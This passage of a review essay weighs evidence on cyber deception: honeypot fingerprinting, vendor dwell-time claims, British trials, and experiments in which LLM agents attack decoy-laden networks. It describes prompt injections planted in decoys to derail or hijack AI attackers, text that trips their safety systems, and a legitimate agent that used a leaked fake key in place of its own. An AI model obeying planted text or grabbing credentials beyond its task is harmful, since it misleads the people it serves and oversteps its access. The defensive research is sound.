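| DiffusionGemma with stored replies | 0.2 seconds | 79% |

All three rows come from tests against a single attacker, Gemini CLI, which also often mistook real applications for honeypots. The exact percentages are therefore less informative than the trend. A stored reply is quick, but it may not reflect the attacker's later actions.

Vero and colleagues also told some honeypots to convince attackers that the application was secure. The average visit rose to 101.9 requests, but recognition rose to 45 percent. An operator who wants to study an attacker for as long as possible might accept that trade-off, but one who needs the honeypot to stay secret would not.

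*LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) describes an SSH honeypot that answers common commands from a stored imitation of a file system and uses a language model only for unfamiliar ones. This saves time, but the model still occasionally invents output. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) reports that language models also have trouble giving the correct date and time.

*InferD* (2026) presents a honeypot that imitates an AI service without running a language model. An attacker can recognize it by its speed, because it can answer within milliseconds while a real model needs seconds, or by asking a question that requires reasoning.

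### Must realism lose?

There is a good argument that defenders cannot keep up with attackers who fingerprint honeypots. Vetterl and Clayton found thousands of differences between honeypots and real servers, so correcting one leaves many others. They first reported problems to Cowrie's developer in March 2017, and by June 2018 he had fixed only one. Operators then have to install each fix, and only 17 of the 3,174 Cowrie honeypots that Srinivasa and colleagues found ran the latest version. Meanwhile, an attacker can add a newly published difference to a scanning program and check for it on every server scanned.

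This argument is strongest against free honeypots that thousands of people run in the same form on the open internet. If a company builds a decoy from the same software as its real servers, the decoy has no published signature.

Fingerprinting also harms production decoys less than it harms research honeynets, because examining a decoy can raise the alarm, whereas the operator of a research honeynet wants the intruder to stay. The administrator of a production decoy has to set the alarm to respond to any connection, though, because Vetterl and Clayton's test left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' own logs. Even after raising the alarm, an intruder who recognizes and skips the other copies can improve their odds, as the decoy formula shows.

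It is unclear how many attackers check whether a system is a honeypot. Vetterl and Clayton cite a 2014 report of attackers using a command that exposed Kippo. But the maintainer of another honeypot told them that the tool still served its purpose, because the Mirai malware it was built to catch did not try to recognize honeypots. Cowrie, one of the best-known honeypots, still drew huge numbers of sessions on the Global Cyber Alliance's network.

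Some malware avoids researchers. Srinivasa and colleagues mention Hide 'n Seek, which contains a list of addresses to skip, including some that belong to security organizations. Skipping addresses that the malware's developers already knew about is much simpler than recognizing a new honeypot.

The WannaCry worm of May 2017 tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it received an answer. A common explanation is that its creators wanted to avoid analysis environments, some of which answer every request. When the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, new copies of the worm began shutting down on ordinary computers too. If that explanation is right, they shut down because those computers now looked like analysis environments.

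Defenders might achieve the same effect deliberately. Vetterl and Clayton expect real attackers to skip some genuine targets to be sure of avoiding honeypots. Bridges and colleagues say that the possibility of a honeypot encourages attackers to check a machine, or try familiar and less valuable methods, before they risk a valuable secret technique. If so, suspicion helps defenders even when their honeypots are poor.

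Tests with AI attackers give mixed support. Cordeiro and colleagues asked their models what they would do next, first without a reminder that honeypots were present and then with one. Models that knew the signs of a honeypot switched from attacking the target to avoiding it in 40 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for the other models. The cases included real services as well as honeypots, but the published figures do not separate the two.

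In the tests by Vero and colleagues, however, mentioning honeypots did not consistently make AI attackers worse at breaking into vulnerable real applications. Claude Code's success rate rose from 92.5 to 98.8 percent, while Gemini CLI's fell from 91.2 to 88.8 percent. But these attackers had only one target and risked nothing by attacking it. An intruder with many targets has more reason to skip one that might be a honeypot, and Pasquini and colleagues mention a recent system by Xie and colleagues that lets AI attackers skip such targets. The professionals in the Tularosa study, by contrast, touched more decoys after a warning, because they had no reliable way to recognize them.

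Attackers' suspicion protects real machines only if those machines share the signs that attackers avoid. An attacker who skips every industrial controller in a data center misses almost no real targets, because real controllers are rarely there. Suppose the pump company has ten decoys with a recognizable flaw and gives the same flaw to ten of its 33 real machines, including the file server. An intruder who avoids machines with the flaw will not reach the drawings on that server. If the intruder ignores the flaw, there is a 50 percent chance that the first flawed machine they try is a decoy.

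## Organizational trials and surveys on dwell time and breach impact

Companies buy decoys hoping to discover intruders sooner and lose less to them. The Tularosa study could measure delay on a simulated network, but its participants had no real business to damage, so evidence about losses has to come from working organizations.

### What dwell time measures

To calculate dwell time, investigators use logs and other traces to work out when the intruder got in, then count the days until someone inside or outside the organization found out. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that in the company's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, an outside party such as the police told them in 34 percent, and the attackers told them in 14 percent. In ransomware cases, 44 percent of victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A ransom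 note therefore ends the dwell time just as an alarm would, even though the damage is already done.

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to the news aggregator Fixed Intel, then rose to 14 by 2025. Defenders have probably become better at detection, but ransomware could have caused much of the fall by itself. Suppose companies always take 100 days to discover spies, while ransomware gangs announce themselves after five. If ransomware's share of intrusions rises from 40 to 60 percent, the median drops from 100 days to five, even though companies find spies no faster.

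The recent rise may also reflect a change in the mix of cases. Mandiant attributes it largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans working in IT jobs at the companies they target.

CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives Mandiant's median dwell time as nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 when an outsider reported it. A decoy might shorten some of the slower cases, but we can't assume it would shorten each by 16 days, because the victim's own staff had missed these intrusions, which probably involve stealthier intruders.

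Better detection can make dwell time look worse. Suppose a group of companies discovers five intrusions after 4, 9, 14, 30 and 60 days, for a median of 14. If the companies then install decoys that reveal two more intruders, who had been inside for 200 and 400 days, the median rises to 30, although the companies are safer than before. Old intrusions are also hard to date because companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that attackers hide on network equipment, lasted an average of 393 days.

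A short dwell time doesn't guarantee a small loss. Grafana Labs discovered its 2026 intrusion about five days after the attackers stole its credentials. That was well below Mandiant's median dwell time, but the company still lost its entire codebase. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, and Mandiant found that the median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

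### The survey behind the 91 percent

Sellers of deception products have claimed that the technology cuts dwell time by more than 90 percent, to 5.5 days. The figure comes from a June 2019 survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) of 208 people in North America, most of whom worked in IT or security. Attivo Networks, which sold deception products, commissioned the research and sponsored it with other vendors. One of them, Illusive, announced what appears to be the same survey as its own sponsored research.

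Survey respondents reported how long their organizations took to detect attackers. Those who used deception and were highly familiar with it reported 5.5 days, 91 percent less than the 60.9 days reported by those unfamiliar with it. OODA Loop's *Network Deception Techniques Cut Dwell Times, Says Report* gives 31.9 days for firms that use deception, which would be a reduction of only 48 percent. But 31.9 days seems to be the average for all respondents, including those who did not use deception.

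Attivo later compared the same 5.5 days with figures from other sources. Attivo Networks (2019) described a 91 percent reduction from an industry average of 78 days, although a fall from 78 to 5.5 is 93 percent. Attivo Networks' *Cyber Deception Reduces Data Breach Costs by Over 51%* (2020) put the reduction at "between 90% and 97%". The release also mentions a median dwell time of 56 days and a mean time to identify a breach of 207 days, and 5.5 days is 90 percent below the first figure and 97 percent below the second.

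| Figure compared with 5.5 days | What it describes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60.9 days | Survey respondents unfamiliar with deception | 91% |
| 78 days | An "industry average" from other studies | 93% |
| 56 days | A median dwell time from other reports | 90% |
| 207 days | A mean time to identify a breach | 97% |

Only the first row compares answers to the same survey, and the two groups it compares differ in more than their use of decoys. A company whose staff know deception technology well probably also has more security staff, better logs and someone who monitors alarms at night.

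These differences could produce the whole gap. Suppose well-staffed companies discover intruders after six days and poorly staffed ones after 60, and that decoys make no difference. If nine in ten users of deception are well staffed but only one in ten non-users is, users will average 11.4 days and non-users 54.6. A survey would then show a 79 percent reduction even though the decoys had no effect. If it compared only the most expert users with people who had never heard of the product, the reduction could reach 90 percent.

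The survey responses are also weak evidence about dwell time. Respondents can't report intrusions they haven't discovered, and people who chose a product may credit it with success. Seventy-one percent said deception had been more valuable than they expected. The sample also seems unusual, because 55 percent of its firms used deception, while the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded six years later that the technology was not widely used.

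*Breaking Through Deception*, a 2025 white paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, cites outside research in which organizations using deception reduced dwell time from 277 days to 181. The 277-day figure matches the average time to identify and contain a breach in IBM's 2022 breach report. If it came from there, it isn't a dwell time, because it includes the weeks spent containing the breach after discovery.

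### A forecast of breach costs

Attivo's 2020 release also claims that companies using deception reduce the cost of a data breach by 51 percent, or $1.98 million per incident. The figure is a forecast, according to Attivo's advertisement for a webinar with the researcher, Kevin Fiscus of Deceptive Defense. He took industry figures for breach costs and "overlayed" the benefits of deception. The release's wording suggests instead that someone compared the losses of companies with and without decoys.

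The arithmetic fits that description, since $1.98 million is 51 percent of about $3.9 million, which is close to the worldwide average breach cost of $3.86 million in IBM's 2020 report. The forecast attributes the savings to faster detection, better response and simpler handling of incidents. It therefore assumes that deception provides these benefits and estimates how much money they save, so it can't be evidence that the benefits exist.

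Fiscus also estimates that deception saves up to 32 percent of a security analyst's time, worth $22,746 a year. According to the release, analysts spend about ten minutes on each incident and waste 26 percent of their day on false alarms, and users of deception report handling decoy alerts 12 times as fast as other alerts.

That last claim is plausible, because an alarm from a decoy needs little interpretation. But a company's other tools still raise false alarms after it installs a decoy. If the pump company's decoy raises one alarm a month, handling it in 50 seconds instead of ten minutes saves the administrator about nine minutes a month. To save a third of an analyst's time, the company would have to switch off most of its other alarms and rely on decoys, which would be risky. The claimed saving is also larger than the total time analysts reportedly waste on false alarms.

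### The British trials

The NCSC set out to collect better evidence. UKAuthority reports that it began with three questions:

- How well does deception reveal intruders who are already inside a network?
- How well does it keep detecting new intrusions?
- Do attackers behave differently when they know that organizations across the country use it?

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw two main uses: honeytokens and similar tripwires for detection, and honeypots for intelligence.

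The NCSC's programme involved 121 British organizations and 14 companies that sell deception products. It included ten product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial control systems. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports the findings, which the agency published in December 2025. The NCSC concluded that deception can work and give defenders a view into many systems, including old or unusual ones. It also found that an organization without a clear strategy risks installing tools that "generate noise rather than insight".

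The NCSC also said that keeping decoys aligned with a changing network takes continuing effort. Inconsistent terminology made it hard for buyers to understand what vendors were offering, so the agency plans to standardize its own vocabulary. Many organizations did not know where to start and wanted impartial advice and real case studies.

Most participants believed deception could offer real value, but the NCSC said measures of outcomes were not readily available. The published findings therefore give no detection rates, times to detection or losses with and without decoys, and no figures for the hours staff spent on upkeep. Participants' opinions are useful for learning what makes a product difficult to run, but not for answering the agency's first two questions. Horizon3.ai, a security company that worked with the NCSC on the programme, nevertheless described the trials in *Beyond the Perimeter*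 as "impartial, real-world validation" of deception.

The question about attackers' behavior is even harder to answer, because 90 percent of participants said they would not publicly announce that they use deception. The other 10 percent may be willing to announce it but never have done so, although ITPro reports that they do. The NCSC suggested that keeping deception secret wastes an opportunity, since some research indicates that attackers lose confidence when they suspect it. The Tularosa results give companies some reason to be more open, because a general warning did not help that study's participants avoid decoys. The NCSC could also announce that many British organizations use deception, without naming any, and watch for changes in attackers' behavior. It would have trouble separating the announcement's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time.

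### Why few organizations use deception

*Breaking Through Deception* describes a test in which someone installed OpenCanary, a free honeypot program, in under 30 minutes with 12 commands. But security professionals surveyed for the paper rated complexity as the greatest barrier to adoption, with an average score of 3.95 out of 5. The paper concludes that the main barriers are matters of perception rather than technical problems.

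Decoys that take half an hour to install can take much longer to run. Suppose the pump company's administrator spends two hours a month keeping its decoys consistent with the real machines, and another half hour on one false alarm a month. That adds 30 hours of work in the first year, 60 times as long as the installation. Many companies can still manage that, but the administrator has to find those hours among more urgent tasks.

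The survey is also very small, with a stated sample of 20. The paper reports that 19 percent of respondents were highly familiar with deception and 52 percent said their organization had not considered it or weren't sure. Neither percentage is possible with 20 people, but both would fit a sample of 21, as four and 11 people. The respondents thought regulatory incentives would encourage adoption most, followed by a clearer return on investment.

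These answers make sense because rules often require organizations to patch software but rarely require them to install decoys. Decoys also succeed infrequently. The pump company's administrator may wait two years for a genuine alarm, and a director reviewing the budget may reasonably question the decoy's purpose.

TechRadar's *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has published voluntary guidance recommending decoys to organizations of different sizes. The agency calls decoys cost-effective and says that companies can add them without major changes to their systems.

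One explanation for slow adoption is that deception provides little benefit. Companies have had honeypots for decades, and if decoys often prevented serious losses, we might expect more buyers to have noticed and vendors to have better evidence than a survey. But prevented losses are hard to see, and most organizations keep their successes secret.

Another explanation is that decoys work well only for organizations with enough staff to maintain them and respond to their alarms. This would fit both the NCSC's warnings and the short dwell times that expert users reported to EMA. But those dwell times would also be short if well-staffed teams found intruders quickly without help from decoys.

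I think the second explanation is more likely for elaborate decoy systems, which need constant attention. It is less convincing for a few honeytokens, because they need little upkeep and a small company only has to make sure someone reads the alert. If small companies gain little even from those, the most likely reason is that intruders don't touch them.

### A trial with random assignment

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning decoys to organizations. They would recruit organizations with separate networks, because an intruder who moved from one site to another could set off an alarm that benefited both. They would then group the organizations by staffing and give decoys to a random half of each group. The other half would receive the same money and staff time for hardening or ordinary monitoring. Otherwise, the decoy group might do better simply because someone was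 paying more attention to its security.

If detection sped up only at the well-staffed sites, staffing would explain why some companies benefit and others don't. If detection didn't speed up at any site, the differences in EMA's survey would probably come from existing differences between companies that buy deception products and those that don't.

The researchers couldn't rely on the organizations to report their own intrusions, because a site that missed an intrusion would appear to have had none. Investigators would have to search every site for signs of intruders at fixed intervals. They could work from logs with all mention of decoys removed, so they wouldn't know which group a site was in.

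The main obstacle is the number of intrusions needed. Suppose that decoys halve the median dwell time from 14 days to seven. Dwell times vary enormously, so it is easier to compare their logarithms. If these have a standard deviation of 1.5, about two thirds of dwell times without decoys fall between three and 63 days. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, each group needs

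n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / ln 2)² ≈ 74 intrusions.

That is about 150 in total. If one organization in ten suffers a serious intrusion each year, a trial the size of the NCSC's would take about 12 years to reach that number.

Hired attackers could make the trial much faster. If they attacked each of the 121 organizations once on an unannounced date, and about 30 of them a second time, the researchers could collect enough attacks within a year and would know exactly when each one began. But hired attackers may touch more decoys than patient spies do, so the researchers would still need to follow real intrusions.

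Losses would take even longer to compare, because most organizations lose nothing in a given year and a few lose a great deal. One very expensive ransomware attack could reverse the difference between the groups' average losses. Counting how many organizations had data stolen or had to stop work would give a more stable result than adding up their losses.

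## Experiments with AI agents as the attackers

Experiments with human attackers are usually small because skilled people are scarce and expensive. An LLM agent can attack identical copies of a network hundreds of times, with decoys in some copies and none in others. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, says it tests its products on AI attackers partly because it could not afford to hire 100 human teams day after day. But 100 runs of one model are more like 100 attempts by one person than attempts by 100 people, so they are weak evidence of how another model would behave.

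### Why an agent might be easier or harder to deceive

An LLM agent works in a loop. Software called a harness gives the model its task and the result of its last action, the model writes the next command, and the harness runs it. The agent learns about the network only from the text its commands return, and the defender controls most of that text.

Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, says models fall for decoys because of how they are trained. He told Big Technology that models learn hacking from public material such as practice exercises, and that their training includes very little data from real company networks. In many practice exercises, a password file left in the open is the intended way in, so training on them could make a model more likely to treat such files as useful. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical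 models on different data.

There are also reasons to expect agents to be harder to deceive. They don't get tired, and their operators lose very little when an attempt fails. Tracebit points out that an agent can read enough of a network's records to notice a decoy that doesn't fit, such as one that nobody has opened for six months.

An AI agent that quickly lists everything in an account is likely to touch a decoy, but its speed leaves the defender less time to respond to the alarm.

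### Horizon3's questionnaire

In June 2026, Kerri Prinos, Lilianne Brush and Cameron Denton of Horizon3 published a study in which 21 AI models answered the Honeyquest questionnaire, which Mario Kahlhofer and colleagues had earlier given to 47 people. According to Horizon3's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the models marked 78.5 percent of the traps as something to attack, while the people marked 37 percent.

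The models marked lines of text in answer to 174 questions and did not carry out any attacks. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), an independent account of the study, notes that they answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The 10,962 answers work out to three per model for each question.

Marking a suspicious line in a questionnaire carries no risk, and the models may simply have marked more lines of every kind. They marked 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, compared with 44 percent for the people. The models marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, while the people were slightly less likely to mark traps than real weaknesses. The white paper doesn't report what share of the harmless lines each group marked, which would help show how much of the gap comes from a general readiness to attack.

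The human sample is also less impressive than Horizon3 suggests. The white paper calls the 47 people "red-teamers" and Antani calls them experts, but the abstract of the original study calls them only "humans". The white paper also claims that every model took more bait than "the best human attackers", but its chart compares the models only with the human average.

Antani told Big Technology that AI attackers click on decoys 92 percent of the time, but that is the rate for the four models that clicked most often, not the average. Horizon3 sells security products and sponsored the interview, so it benefits from the higher figure.

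The white paper's most surprising claim is that models recognize traps and attack them anyway. When a model mentioned a suspected trap in its reasoning, it went on to attack a trap 73 percent of the time, but not necessarily the one it suspected. In one of the paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly identifies two lines as decoys and then attacks a third, which it considers genuine. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 attacks a trap after writing, "Nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait." A third model suspects the line it attacks, but treats a trap as only one possibility. The 73 percent therefore seems to include both models that ignored their suspicions and models that noticed one trap but missed another.

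Decoys made people in the original study miss more of the real weaknesses, but they made no significant difference to the models. Horizon3 therefore recommends using decoys to detect AI attackers, not to lead them away from real targets. These results come from a questionnaire, so they can't establish how well decoys would do either in a real attack.

### The same defense with and without deception

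In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested agents that could act. The target was a small web service that held made-up records and had a debugging page that leaked a working key. An agent succeeded if it used the key to export the records. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions with the leak in place, 20 with the page removed, and 20 where the page gave a fake key. An agent that used the fake key lost access to the service for 15 minutes.

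| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the defense identified the agent and cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Supplies a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Most studies of deception lack a condition like the middle row, where the leak is removed but no fake key is added. Without it, the fake key would seem to have prevented 20 thefts. Removing the leak was enough to prevent them all, and the fake key added detection.

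However, the leak was the agent's only way to the records, so removing it left no thefts for deception to prevent. To learn whether deception stops thefts that hardening misses, researchers would need a target with a second weakness that stays open in every version.

Another of Ghifiardi's tests comes closer to this. He gave an attacking program a valid key, as if it had already stolen one, and had it try to log in to a decoy. The resulting alarm cut off the program's access, and the service refused its next export 303 milliseconds after the login attempt began. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. The attacker was a script, not an LLM agent, but the test shows how quick detection can prevent a theft that ordinary access checks would allow.

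Decoys can also fail completely if the attacker has an easier option. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. The agent found the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. It did the same against a second set of decoys. However, both sessions began from the same random seed and used exactly the same amount of text, so they count as little more than one observation. The result still illustrates why defenders should put bait where an attacker has to look.

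These experiments used models with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Both models are small enough to run on a single computer and much weaker than the leading commercial models. In the main experiment, Ghifiardi also told the agent which addresses to try. In a later test with several agents, all 90 attempts to export the records went to an address that didn't exist, so the defense wasn't the only reason they failed.

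### Sending attackers to a copy

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested stronger attackers on web applications with known flaws. Before each attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's source code, predicted where an attacker would strike, and planned fake pages and credentials. A router monitored the traffic and, once a visitor touched a fake or attacked a predicted weak point, sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application with a fake secret.

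The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies began using within weeks of its release in July 2026. In the control condition, the applications had no defense.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real application compromised, no defense | Real application compromised, with defense | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the defense | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
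| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the first set of tasks were valid, but the reduction is still large. Many of its attacks succeeded against the wrong machine. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests. Roh and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model added new traps during the attack, but found no significant improvement.

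The fakes may have contributed less than these results suggest. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic defense, the router identified the attacker from a hostile request to a predicted weak point rather than from contact with a fake. A conventional filter could have blocked those requests. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their defense with blocking, so the experiment can't show whether sending attackers to a copy protects an application better than blocking them.

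Unlike blocking, the copy can deceive the person who launched the attack. Across both versions of the defense, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs. Every attacker had instructions to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts.

The router's task was also unrealistically easy because all the attacker's requests reached it through a single channel. On the open internet, an attacker could change addresses and start again as a new visitor.

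Roh and colleagues also describe two systems that leave the real vulnerability reachable and try to make the bait more attractive. AgentSnare uses a series of clues to lead an agent to a decoy machine simulated by a language model. Attackers failed to compromise any of the 15 real targets, even with three attempts at each. AgentTrap places fake access points next to the vulnerable one and gives the agent false feedback that accumulates. It reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. The difference in results could come from the attackers or the tasks, since nobody has tested the two systems under the same conditions.

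### Text written for AI attackers

Some defenses exploit the way language models process text. In 2024, Dario Pasquini and two colleagues presented Mantis, which places prompt injections in decoy services to disrupt an AI attacker or turn its own tools against it. They reported that it was over 95 percent effective. Models now resist prompt injections better. Pasquini and colleagues have also since warned that taking control of an attacker's machine can count as hacking back.

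In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky present a similar set of defenses called CHeaT. It uses misleading text to hide real assets, honeytokens designed for language models, and traps that keep an agent in a loop. The weaknesses it exploits include models' limited memory and the way models split text into pieces before reading it.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tests short pieces of planted text that trigger an AI attacker's own safety systems, so that the model or its provider stops the attack. Five models attacked a cloud account in 152 runs. They gained full administrator access in 57 percent of runs on an account without decoys and in 5 percent when one decoy contained such text. No run used a decoy without the text, so the results can't separate the text's effect from the decoy's, although an ordinary decoy would be unlikely to stop an agent by itself. Tracebit did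 not test the method on models with their safety systems removed, and it may fail against them.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) makes a better comparison, because the control accounts already contained ordinary decoys. Seven models attacked in 773 runs of up to two hours each. Tracebit added nine kinds of trap, separately and together, including false leads and encrypted files that took work to crack. Agents achieved at least one objective in 70 of 71 control runs, but in only 13 of 70 runs with all nine kinds of trap.

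The most effective trap that Tracebit describes was a fake security report that listed real targets as decoys. With this report alone, four of the models achieved an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40.

In an earlier test, Tracebit found that telling agents that decoys might be present cut the rate of full compromise from 20 to 3 percent. The general warning in the Tularosa study had no such clear effect on people. As hrbrmstr notes, Tracebit's result seems to conflict with Horizon3's finding that models attack traps they have recognized. One explanation is that an agent in a real network has to decide what to do next, while a model answering a questionnaire can mark every line. A defender can't add a warning to the attacker's instructions, but the fake report may have the same effect from inside the network.

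Ordinary decoys still detect most AI attackers. In Brucato (2026), *Webinar*, Tracebit reports that in 95.9 percent of cases in a test of ten models, decoys raised the alarm before the attack succeeded. The median warning was eight minutes, too short for an administrator who reads alerts once an hour. In the later tests, agents achieved an objective within five minutes in 41 of the 71 control runs. Against attackers this fast, an alarm may have to cut off access automatically.

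### False alarms from legitimate agents

False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page anyway. It used the fake key it found there instead of its own, and the service cut it off. In another test, a legitimate agent saw the bait but did not use it.

Two agents are too few to estimate how often this happens, but even a low rate could matter. Suppose the pump company gives an AI assistant 100 tasks a day and the assistant uses a decoy in one task out of 1,000. That adds about 36 false alarms a year to the 12 from employees and inventory software. If the company has one intrusion a year and the decoy has a 50 percent chance of catching it, about 1 percent of the decoy's alarms are genuine, compared with 4 percent without the assistant.

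Tracebit argues that legitimate agents are less likely than intruders to encounter its traps, because they usually look up one secret while an intruder lists them all. This is reasonable for narrow tasks, but an assistant diagnosing a broken system may search it as widely as an intruder would.

Roh and colleagues tested for false alarms with a program that followed ordinary links, and their router never mistook it for an attacker in 117 runs. The program did not log in, search or upload files, so the result is weak evidence of how the router would treat real users or AI assistants. The router never returns a visitor from the copy to the real application. An employee sent there by mistake could spend days entering orders that the company would never receive. Ghifiardi recommends temporary restrictions that an administrator can reverse, such as his 15-minute cutoff.

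### Identifying the model behind an attack

In Tracebit's tests, the text that stopped one company's models often differed from the text that stopped another's. A defender who knows which model is attacking could therefore choose a more effective trap.

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether their fake services, which give visitors a credential only after they write something, could identify the model behind an attacking agent. The services identified which of 15 models an agent used with about 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. If an agent named its model, the system normally accepted the answer. Otherwise, it compared the agent's writing with samples from each model.

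The researchers used the agent's behavior to identify which of four harnesses it was running in, and were correct in 92 percent of runs. For example, some harnesses hide passwords from the model, so the agent later tries to log in with the blanked-out version. Others stop a slow command after a certain time.

When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give false names, the stated names became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify each model. The writing comparison always returns the closest known model, so it will misidentify a new one. Because many people use the same models, a defender who identifies the model still doesn't know who sent it.

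### Human biases or flaws of their own

Some agents in Tracebit's tests behaved as if they were committing the sunk cost fallacy. During one trap, the model GLM wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." In another, which put encrypted files in its way, GLM took an average of 31 minutes to achieve its first objective, compared with four minutes without the files. It still achieved that objective in all ten runs.

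Persistence may be sensible for an agent, as it may have been for the professionals in the Tularosa study. An agent with two hours and no penalty for failure loses little by continuing. To show a sunk cost effect, researchers would have to vary only the effort already spent. They could stop an agent halfway through a trap and make two copies. One would keep the full record of its failed attempts, while the other would get the same facts about the file in a note written by someone else. If the first copy continued for longer, its past effort would be influencing it. Researchers can't copy a human attacker, so the bias should be easier to test in AI agents.

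Other weaknesses have no close human equivalent. A person can carry on after reading text that sets off a model's safety systems, and people don't split words into pieces the way a language model does. The fake security report might also fool a human intruder, because it relies on the attacker trusting a document that appears to come from the company's own staff.

The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes another study that suggests AI agents differ from human experts. Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models, and all of them broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. An intruder is most likely to encounter decoys at these stages, so an agent that stops there may have lacked the skill to continue rather than been deceived.

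### Whether the results will last

Horizon3 concludes that greater capability doesn't protect a model from traps, but its figures are mixed across versions of the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 took 92 percent of the bait, version 4.7 took 77 percent and version 4.8 took 73 percent. GPT-5.4 took 82 percent and GPT-5.5 took 72 percent. But Kimi K2 Thinking took 61 percent, and the newer Kimi K2.5 took 92 percent.

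Tracebit reports that more capable models are harder to deceive. Against all nine traps, OpenAI's Astra achieved an objective in 8 of 10 runs, while four other models achieved none in a combined 40 runs. The traps still increased Astra's average running time from 9 to 81 minutes and reduced the average number of objectives it achieved from 2.4 to 1.1. Tracebit also expects developers to train future models on its research, so defenders will have to keep testing and changing their traps. This is probably true, but it is also a good reason to buy a service that does the testing.

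Attackers can sometimes get an AI agent past a trap with a better prompt, without waiting for a new model, as happened in the honeypot tests by Cordeiro and colleagues. Traps that depend on a model's quirks may therefore suddenly stop working. A fake key that looks exactly like a real one should keep working longer, because an agent can avoid it only by ignoring real keys too.

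## When a model of attacker behavior is a model of a mind

To choose the right trap for an intruder, a defender has to predict what the intruder will do next. A model of a mind predicts this by representing the intruder's beliefs, goals or ways of reasoning. Much simpler programs can also predict behavior, sometimes just as well.

### Five predictions from one log

Suppose an intruder leaves this record at the pump company:

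| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | Logs in to a laptop with an employee's stolen password | Success |
| 10:05 | Searches the laptop for files with "drawing" in the name | Nothing useful |
| 10:11 | Tries the same password on the file server | Failure |
| 10:14 | Tries it on the file server again | Failure |

At 10:15 the intruder might try the password again, look for another one, or settle for installing cryptocurrency-mining software. The numbers used below to predict this choice are hypothetical.

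The simplest method counts how often earlier intruders took each action:

P(a) = n(a) / N.

If 500 of 1,000 earlier actions were searches, 300 were logins and 200 were installations, the method predicts a search regardless of what is in the log it is given.

A Markov chain looks at the last action and counts what usually followed it:

P(b follows a) = n(a then b) / n(a).

If earlier intruders followed a login attempt with another attempt 45 percent of the time, a search 35 percent of the time and an installation 20 percent of the time, the chain predicts another login attempt. The prediction does not depend on anything before 10:14, including the search for drawings.

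Goal recognition by inverse planning assumes that intruders choose sensible actions for their goals, then works backward with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal).

Suppose stealing drawings and mining cryptocurrency are equally likely goals at first. If a drawing thief is four times as likely as a miner to search for "drawing" and twice as likely to try the file server, seeing both actions makes the odds 8 to 1 in favor of drawings, or about 89 percent. The program then works out what a drawing thief should do next. The password has failed twice, so the program predicts that the attacker will look for another one.

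Instance-based learning is a theory of memory and choice in which people decide by recalling how similar decisions turned out. Each memory i has an activation,

A_i = ln(Σ t^−d) + similarity to the present situation + random noise,

where the sum covers each time t since the event occurred and d, the rate of forgetting, is usually 0.5. The model turns activations into weights and chooses the action with the highest weighted average outcome:

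P_i = e^(A_i/τ) / Σ e^(A_j/τ), V = Σ P_i × u_i.

Here u_i is the remembered outcome and τ controls how much the strongest memories dominate. If we set τ to 1 and ignore similarity and noise, a memory's weight is proportional to 1/√t. The successful login 16 minutes ago has a weight of 0.25, and the failures four minutes and one minute ago have weights of 0.5 and 1. If the success gained 10 points and each failure lost 1, the value of another login is (2.5 − 0.5 − 1) / 1.75, or about 0.57. The model predicts another login unless searching has a higher value. If the success had been 100 minutes ago, the value would be about −0.31.

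A theory-of-mind agent compares several complete models of the intruder, each with its own goals, beliefs and habits of reasoning. One of them might commit the sunk cost fallacy and carry on as long as

expected reward ≥ −λ × sunk cost,

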